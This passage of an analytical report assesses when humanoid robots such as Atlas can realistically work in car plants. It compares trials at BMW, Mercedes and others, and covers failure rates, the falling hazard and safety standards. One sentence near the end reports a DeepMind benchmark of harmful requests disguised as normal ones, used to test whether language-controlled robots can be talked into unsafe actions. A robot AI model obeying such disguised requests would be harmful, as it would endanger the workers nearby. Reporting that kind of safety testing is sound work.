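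Stretch is the closest precedent for how long this takes. Boston Dynamics unveiled it in 2021, and DHL announced the first commercial deployment in 2023. In May 2025, the two companies signed a memorandum covering more than 1,000 additional robots. If the production Atlas followed the same pace, it would start work in early 2028 and get its first very large order around 2030. Atlas has a harder job than Stretch, but it has an owner committed to using it, and AI for robots has improved a lot since 2021.

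Spot took longer to spread. It went on general sale in 2020, but in 2023 many buyers were still innovation teams trying out a few robots. By June 2026, some customers had dozens. That history gives no reason to expect a factory to go from its first humanoids to several hundred within a year.

A start in 2028 therefore looks achievable if it means a small group of robots sorting a limited range of parts, with people available to help. Playter seemed to expect something similar, as The Decoder reported him saying that it could be years before the robots replaced human workers. The evidence for "full-scale deployment" in 2028, the phrase Kia used in April, is much weaker. It would be stronger if Boston Dynamics published a success rate and a count of interventions from several weeks of work in the plant itself, ideally before the end of 2027.

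West Point's date is plausible on the same modest terms, but it depends on when Atlas starts at the Metaplant. If that happens only at the end of 2028, Kia may have as little as six months of results to learn from while it prepares its software and retrains the robots on its own parts. A one-year delay at the Metaplant would almost certainly push West Point into 2030.

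## Humanoid robots in other car factories, and the safety rules, 2024 to 2026

BMW has a humanoid robot sorting parts in South Carolina, two years before Atlas is due to start the same job at the Metaplant. Mercedes-Benz, Toyota and several Chinese carmakers have also run trials. Almost every figure from these projects comes from a company that makes or uses the robots.

### BMW in Spartanburg and Leipzig

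BMW signed an agreement with the Californian robot maker Figure AI in January 2024. More than a year later, *Fortune* reported, citing BMW, that one robot at a time had been practising at the Spartanburg plant outside production hours. The robot, a Figure 02, then moved to live production. It took sheet-metal parts from a rack and placed three of them on a fixture, to within about 5 mm, for ordinary robot arms to weld.

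Figure reported in November 2025 that its robot had run for 1,250 hours over about ten months and loaded more than 90,000 parts for 30,000 cars. Figure's targets were 84 seconds for each set of three parts, over 99% of parts placed correctly, and no human intervention during a shift. The totals average one set every 150 seconds, so the robot either spent a lot of time waiting for the line or often missed its target speed. The forearm broke more often than any other part of the robot.

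In June 2026 BMW gave the newer Figure 03 a parts sequencing job, as Boeriu (2026) reported in *BMW's New Robot Is Sorting Car Parts in South Carolina*. Parts arrive mixed in large containers. According to Küstür (2026), in *BMW’nin yeni fabrika çalışanı Figure 03 robotu oldu*, the robot lifts them out one by one, puts them in order in a trolley and takes the trolley to a collection point. An automated tugger train or a self-driving transporter then takes the trolley to the line.

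That is very close to what Atlas is supposed to do in Georgia. BMW's vice president for logistics, Ulrich Wieland, told *The New York Times* in August that the robots were "still slower than humans" but improving quickly, according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026). He didn't say how much slower they were.

BMW is also widening its tests in Leipzig, Germany, according to eWeek's *BMW’s Humanoid Robot Push Tests the IT Backbone Behind Factory AI* (2026). The robot there is AEON, which has wheels at the ends of its legs and is made by the Swedish technology company Hexagon. BMW planned to start a pilot in the summer of 2026 with two AEON robots working on battery assembly and component manufacturing. Volvo has begun training AEON for repetitive and strenuous work in Ghent, Belgium, and wants to use it in production by mid-2027, according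 to Guyot's *Après BMW et Mercedes, Volvo fait entrer des robots humanoïdes* (2026).

### The Mercedes-Benz test

The most useful result for judging Atlas is in Parada's announcement of Gemini Robotics 2.5, which Google DeepMind released on 10 November 2026. In this test, Gemini Robotics models controlled Apollo 2, a humanoid made by the Texan company Apptronik, but they are also meant for Atlas.

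The robots worked on active Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. They picked metal brackets from bins of loose parts in the order the line needed them and put each one into a sorted container. One model, Gemini Robotics ER, kept track of the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). DeepMind reported a 96% success rate and called the test a proof of concept.

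DeepMind did not disclose how long the test ran, how many parts the robots sorted, how fast they worked or how often people helped them, as Monitor's *Googlova umetna inteligenca v Mercedesovih tovarnah razvršča avtomobilske dele* (2026) pointed out. There was no comparison with human workers either.

The precision of the 96% success rate depends on the number of attempts, which is not given. If the robots succeeded in 48 of 50 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be from 86% to over 99%. If they succeeded in 960 of 1,000, the range narrows to about 95% to 97%. It is also unclear what counted as one attempt. If DeepMind scored whole containers of, say, ten brackets, a 96% success rate would mean that the robots placed about 99.6% of individual brackets correctly.

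Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that a few weeks of extra training had significantly improved the robots' performance, and that performance fell only slightly when they moved to the real line (宋子乔, 2026, *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*). The small drop is encouraging for Kia, which is counting on skills learned at one site to work at another. But Cardenas is selling the robot, and he gave no numbers for the drop.

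Mercedes took more than two and a half years to get this far. In March 2024, when Axios' *Humanoid robots are joining Mercedes' assembly line* (2024) described the first plans, it was still exploring possible jobs for Apollo. A year later it was training a handful of robots and had invested a low double-digit million-euro sum in Apptronik, according to Reuters' *Mercedes-Benz takes stake in robotics maker Apptronik, tests robots in factories* (2025). That investment makes Mercedes an interested party too. Its production chief at the time, Jörg Burzer, told WardsAuto that the company was training the robots on tasks "away from the workforce".

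### Tesla, Agility and the Chinese carmakers

Tesla has the most ambitious plans for humanoid robots but has made little use of them in its factories. It announced in June 2024 that two of its Optimus humanoids were working in a factory, and Elon Musk later predicted thousands by the end of 2025. In January 2026 he told investors that Optimus was still in research and development and that Tesla's factories were not using it in a material way. Tesla has since ended Model S and Model X production in California to make room for building Optimus.

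Agility Robotics, an American company, has made more progress with a narrower job. Its robot Digit carries plastic totes between shelves, carts and conveyors. At a warehouse that the logistics company GXO runs in Flowery Branch, Georgia, Digit moved its 100,000th tote in November 2025, about 17 months after starting commercial work there. It averaged fewer than 300 totes per working day, which is less than Stretch can unload in half an hour. In February 2026, after a year-long pilot, Toyota's Canadian subsidiary agreed to use Digit in Ontario, where seven of the robots are planned to unload totes of car parts.

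In China, UBTech has tried its Walker humanoids at factories belonging to BYD, Zeekr, Nio and others, where they have sorted parts, moved boxes and checked quality. Its chief brand officer, Michael Tam, told the *Financial Times* in January 2026 that the Walker S2 was 30 to 50% as productive as a person, and only on certain tasks such as stacking boxes. UBTech was aiming for 80% by 2027. Many of its orders have come from centres that collect training data, so its sales figures are a poor measure of how many robots work in car plants.

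Xiaomi, which makes both phones and cars, reported in March 2026 that its humanoid had spent three hours loading nuts onto a car part at a workstation. The robot kept up with the line's 76-second pace and fitted the nuts on both sides correctly 90.2% of the time, which comes to roughly 14 failures in 142 cycles.

| Robot and task | Robots and duration | Speed | Success rate | Human help | Measured by |
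|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 02, loading metal parts, BMW | One at a time in early tests; 1,250 hours | Target of 84 seconds per set | Target above 99% | Target of none per shift | Figure and BMW |
| Figure 03, sequencing, BMW | Since June 2026; number not given | Slower than people | Not given | Not given | BMW |
| AEON, batteries and components, BMW | Two planned from summer 2026 | Not given | Not given | Not given | No figures yet |
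| Apollo 2, sorting brackets, Mercedes | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 96% | Not disclosed | Google DeepMind |
| Optimus, basic factory tasks, Tesla | Two in 2024 | Not given | Not given | Not given | Tesla |
| Digit, unloading totes, Toyota Canada | Seven planned after a one-year pilot | Not given | Not given | Not given | Agility and Toyota |
| Walker S2, boxes and quality checks | Number in car plants unclear | 30 to 50% of a person's output | Not given | Not given | UBTech |
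| Xiaomi's humanoid, loading nuts | Three hours | 76 seconds per cycle | 90.2% | Described as autonomous | Xiaomi |

UBTech's range is the only one here that compares a robot's output with a person's. It extends from below to above 40% of human speed, the speed Atlas would need to pay for itself within two years even if it ran around the clock.

Kia has about as much time as BMW and Mercedes needed. BMW took 29 months from its agreement with Figure to its sequencing trial, and Mercedes took about 32 from its first plans to the DeepMind result. Kia has at least 31 months between December 2026 and the start of its window in July 2029, and Atlas has already sorted parts in a trial at the Metaplant. A small group of robots sorting parts at West Point by then would be in line with what other carmakers have managed, but several hundred would be far more than the handful per site that the American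 and European projects have involved so far.

### What a 96% success rate means on a line

At one pick a minute, a robot that succeeds 96% of the time fails every 25 minutes on average, or about 19 times in an eight-hour shift. At 99.9%, it fails about once every 17 hours. That increase of 3.9 percentage points removes 39 of every 40 failures.

How long each failure lasts matters just as much. Suppose each attempt takes one minute, the robot succeeds with probability p, and a failure costs r extra minutes, including the time someone needs to put the part in place. The robot's output, as a share of what it would be without failures, is then

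output = 1 / (1 + (1 − p) × r)

| Success rate | Average time between failures | Output if recovery takes 30 seconds | 5 minutes | 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 minutes | 95% | 67% | 25% |
| 96% | 25 minutes | 98% | 83% | 45% |
| 99% | 1 hour 40 minutes | 99.5% | 95% | 77% |
| 99.9% | 16 hours 40 minutes | almost 100% | 99.5% | 97% |

A robot that fails 4% of the time and recovers in 30 seconds gets more done than one that fails 1% of the time and waits five minutes for help. It also gets slightly more done than one that fails 0.1% of the time and needs half an hour to restart. So Boston Dynamics' work on teaching Atlas to deal with dropped parts could increase the robot's output even if it drops just as many.

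As with battery swaps, a stock of finished carts can cover a short failure in the sorting area, but a robot on the assembly line has no such reserve.

All this assumes that somebody notices the failure. If the robot puts the wrong bracket in a slot and carries on, the sorting area loses no time, and the mistake turns up when a worker tries to fit the part. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) describes a DeepMind model meant to catch some of these errors by checking whether a step has worked and suggesting a correction. Even if such a check caught nine mistakes in ten, a robot with a 4% error rate would still pass on one wrong part in every 250.

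Fixed robots set a very high standard. Manufacturers of industrial arms commonly quote tens of thousands of hours between hardware breakdowns, and say their arms return to the same point within a tenth of a millimetre. At 60,000 hours between breakdowns, a thousand arms each running 6,000 hours a year would break down about 100 times a year, or once every 60 operating hours across the whole factory. A thousand humanoids each making one pick a minute with a 99.9% success rate would fail at 60 picks an hour.

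The comparison is somewhat unfair to the humanoids, because a failed pick might take seconds to fix, while a broken welding arm might take hours. Much of a welding arm's reliability also comes from the fixtures and conveyors around it. A humanoid that could work without them would save their cost, but it would have to handle all the variation they remove.

### Why a humanoid is dangerous when it loses power

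In an emergency, the controller of an industrial arm bolted to the floor cuts the power, and brakes lock the joints so the arm stays where it is. A standing humanoid needs its motors to keep its balance, so cutting the power can make it fall.

As a rough estimate, a straight rod with Atlas's height of 1.9 metres and mass of 90 kg would topple from a slight lean to the floor in a little over a second, and its top end would hit at about 7.5 metres a second. The fall would release around 840 joules, about as much energy as a 25 kg box dropped from 3.4 metres. A real robot would partly crumple at the knees and land less hard, but it might also be carrying a 30 kg part.

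Locking Atlas's joints keeps it upright only if its weight is over its feet. If the joints locked in the middle of a step, the robot would tip over.

Engineers distinguish three kinds of stop. A category 0 stop removes power at once. A category 1 stop brings the machine to a controlled halt and then removes power, while a category 2 stop halts it but leaves the motors powered. For a humanoid, category 2 means standing still and balancing, which works as long as its sensors, computers and battery do. Category 1 could mean kneeling or sitting down before the power goes off, but this takes time and clear floor space. An emergency stop normally has to end with the power off, so a humanoid needs a way to get down safely or enough empty space around it to fall.

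### What the standards and US rules require

The main international standard for factory robots is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization revised in February 2025. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers its installation and use. Both replace 2011 versions, according to IBF Solutions' *New edition of standards for robot safety and collaborative robots*.

ISO 10218 requires the company installing a robot to assess the risks and reduce them, but not necessarily with a fence. Laser scanners, for instance, can slow an arm as someone approaches and stop it before that person is within reach. An arm can also work beside people if its force and speed are too low to injure them. The 2025 version brings these rules for shared work into the standard itself, according to *Introduction to robot safety standards*. A robot is usually limited to 250 mm a second while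 someone teaches it by hand inside its guarded area.

These safety standards don't cover the risk of a humanoid robot falling over. BSI, the British standards body, described the gap in a proposal for a new standard. ISO 10218, the industrial robot standard, doesn't address the risks of a robot moving around, the standard for driverless trucks excludes machines that have to balance, and the one for service robots doesn't apply in factories.

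The new standard, ISO 25785-1, covers robots that need active control to stay upright and could become unstable without power, including two-legged, four-legged and wheeled balancing robots. In June 2026 it was a committee draft, an early version that national experts review (ISO, 2026, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*). Novanta, a component maker with people in the working group, says development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline (Novanta, 2026, *how global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*).

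On that schedule, ISO would publish the standard around July 2028. Atlas could start at the Metaplant before then, but Kia would have about a year to apply the standard before its own robots arrive. Part 1 covers the robot itself. Kia may have to wait longer for the rules it needs most, on fitting such robots into a workplace, because they will be in a separate Part 2 that ISO has yet to develop. The Part 1 draft excludes robots whose travel a person controls entirely, so it may not cover Atlas while a trainer steers it to record demonstrations.

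ISO standards are voluntary. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces workplace safety, and it covers private employers in Georgia directly. OSHA has no regulation specifically for robots. After robot accidents, it relies on its general machine-guarding rule, 29 CFR 1910.212, and on the General Duty Clause, which requires employers to protect workers from recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious harm. It also accepts ISO 10218 and its American counterpart, R15.06, as the consensus standards for industrial robots.

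| Rules | Status | Fences | Speed | Work beside people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | Revised in 2025, voluntary | A fence or an adequate alternative | 250 mm a second for teaching by hand; otherwise depends on distance or force | Possible if the robot keeps its distance or can't hit hard |
| ISO 25785-1 | Committee draft in June 2026 | Not final | Not final | Not final; Part 2 will cover installation |
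| OSHA rules | In force | Guarding required, by a barrier or a device | No specific limit | The employer must control recognised hazards |

So Hyundai and Kia can legally use Atlas without a fence before the new standard exists. They would have to make their own case that the arrangement is safe, and if somebody got hurt, OSHA could ask them to justify that judgment. The cautious choice for 2028 would be to keep people out of the sorting area while the robots work, with scanners or light curtains at its edges. Agility has used guarded work areas like this for Digit. The Group would lose some of the flexibility it wants from a humanoid, though a sorting area is fairly easy to close off.

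### What Atlas does when someone comes near

Boston Dynamics lists human detection and "fenceless guarding" among Atlas's safety features. Cameras give the robot a 360-degree view, and when someone comes too close, it pauses and remains standing until they leave. It also has padding and few places where a finger could get caught.

The company has not published the distance at which Atlas stops, how long stopping takes or how often it fails to detect someone. How large the distance has to be can be estimated with the method used for fixed arms, plus an allowance for a fall:

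S = vₕ(t₁ + t₂) + vᵣt₁ + b + F

Here vₕ is the speed of the approaching person, vᵣ the speed of the robot, t₁ the time the robot takes to react, t₂ the time it takes to stop, b the distance it covers while stopping, and F how far it reaches if it falls over. The usual assumption for a walking person is 1.6 metres a second. Suppose that Atlas walks at 1 metre a second, reacts in 0.2 seconds and stops in another 0.8, covering 0.4 metres. Then

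S = 1.6 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.2 + 0.4 + 1.9 = 4.1 metres

Nearly half of that distance allows for a fall. If Boston Dynamics could show that a paused Atlas practically never falls, the distance would shrink to 2.2 metres.

The difference affects how much work the robot gets done. If the robot loses ten seconds each time somebody crosses the zone, it loses about 3% of its working time when that happens every five minutes, and a third when it happens every 30 seconds. A 4.1-metre zone covers more than three times the floor area of a 2.2-metre one, so many more people would cross it.

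A pause protects a person only if the cameras detect them, and they may be crouching behind a rack or carrying a box that hides their face. Safety engineers usually want this detection to run on separate, certified equipment, so that a fault in the software that runs the robot's tasks can't also disable the protection. Boston Dynamics hasn't said publicly how Atlas meets this requirement.

Someone might also talk a language-controlled robot into doing something unsafe. When DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5, the model that moves the arms and hands, it also released a test of hundreds of harmful requests disguised as normal ones. DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of them, compared with 82% for the earlier Gemini Robotics ER 2, 凤凰网 reported. Neither score is for Gemini Robotics 2.5.

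### The argument over whether humanoids are ready

In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, the roboticist and iRobot co-founder Rodney Brooks argued that robots can't learn fine handwork mainly from watching people, because people rely on touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and engineers have no good way to record what they sense. Brooks also advised people to stay at least three metres away from a full-size walking robot, and predicted that successful "humanoids" would eventually have wheels.

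DeepMind's results from July 2026 gave him some support. With five-fingered hands, Apollo screwed in a light bulb in only 36% of attempts and tied a rubbish bag in 44%, according to humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* (2026). It picked objects up from the floor 45.7% of the time.

Four months later, success rates were much higher on some tasks. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reported that Gemini Robotics 2.5 succeeded at closing a toolbox 93% of the time, up from 0% for the earlier model, at taking down a hanging mug and placing it on a table 75% of the time, up from 29%, and at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan 52% of the time, up from 0%. Across more than 200 tasks, success rates rose by 30 to 100% in relative terms, and the robots worked 20 to 30% faster. These are DeepMind's own laboratory tests, and a 52% success rate is too low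 to be useful in a factory. Still, at this pace it would be unwise to treat a failure from mid-2026 as a limit on what Atlas can do in 2029.

Brooks's objection also applies more to assembly than to sorting rigid parts, so it matters more for the Group's 2030 date for assembly than for Kia's 2029 start.

Durability is a separate problem. He Xiaopeng, who runs the Chinese carmaker XPeng, said in November 2025 that when his company tried using its humanoid to drive screws, a hand lasted only about a month. XPeng decided to start the robot in jobs such as receptionist and tour guide instead. If Atlas's hands wore out as fast, replacing them could cost more than the $20,000 a year assumed earlier for all its upkeep. Picking up parts should wear the fingers less than driving screws, but Boston Dynamics hasn't published how long they last.

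Ken Goldberg of the University of California, Berkeley, argues that robots lack data. In *Science Robotics* in August 2025, he estimated that a person would need 100,000 years, or nearly 900 million hours, to read the text used to train a large language model, and wrote that robots have nothing comparable. Boston Dynamics hopes to collect "millions of hours" of data within five years. The comparison is rough, because an hour of reading isn't equivalent to an hour of sorting, and a robot that only sorts car parts doesn't need the breadth of a chatbot. Goldberg recommends using conventional engineering to make robots useful enough that customers buy them, then collecting data while the robots work. The Group's plan is similar, except that its own factories are the customers.

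Melonee Wise, formerly chief product officer at Agility, told *IEEE Spectrum* in 2025 that she didn't think anyone had found a use that needed several thousand humanoids in one building. The Group doesn't need such a use, because its 25,000 robots would average about 180 for each of its 139 factories. That is still far more than any American or European car plant described here is using.

Ben Armstrong, who directs MIT's Industrial Performance Center, called humanoids a potential "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem", because simpler machines can do many repetitive jobs for less. GM's product chief, Sterling Anderson, has said that hands are useful in a factory but that "it's not clear that legs are". GM is testing robots that have arms and hands but don't walk, according to Carscoops.

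Makers reply that one machine able to do many jobs will be cheaper than many special ones. Some customers are willing to act on that claim. Robotics & Automation News reported in *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) that GXO has agreed to use up to 1,000 Apollo robots in its warehouses over four years, but only if trials succeed. The agreement shows that demand exists outside the companies that own robot makers.

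A fair test of walking and wheeled robots would give both the same sorting job and compare the cost per part. BMW is in a good position to run this test because it has the walking Figure 03 in Spartanburg and the wheeled AEON in Leipzig, but so far it has given them different work.
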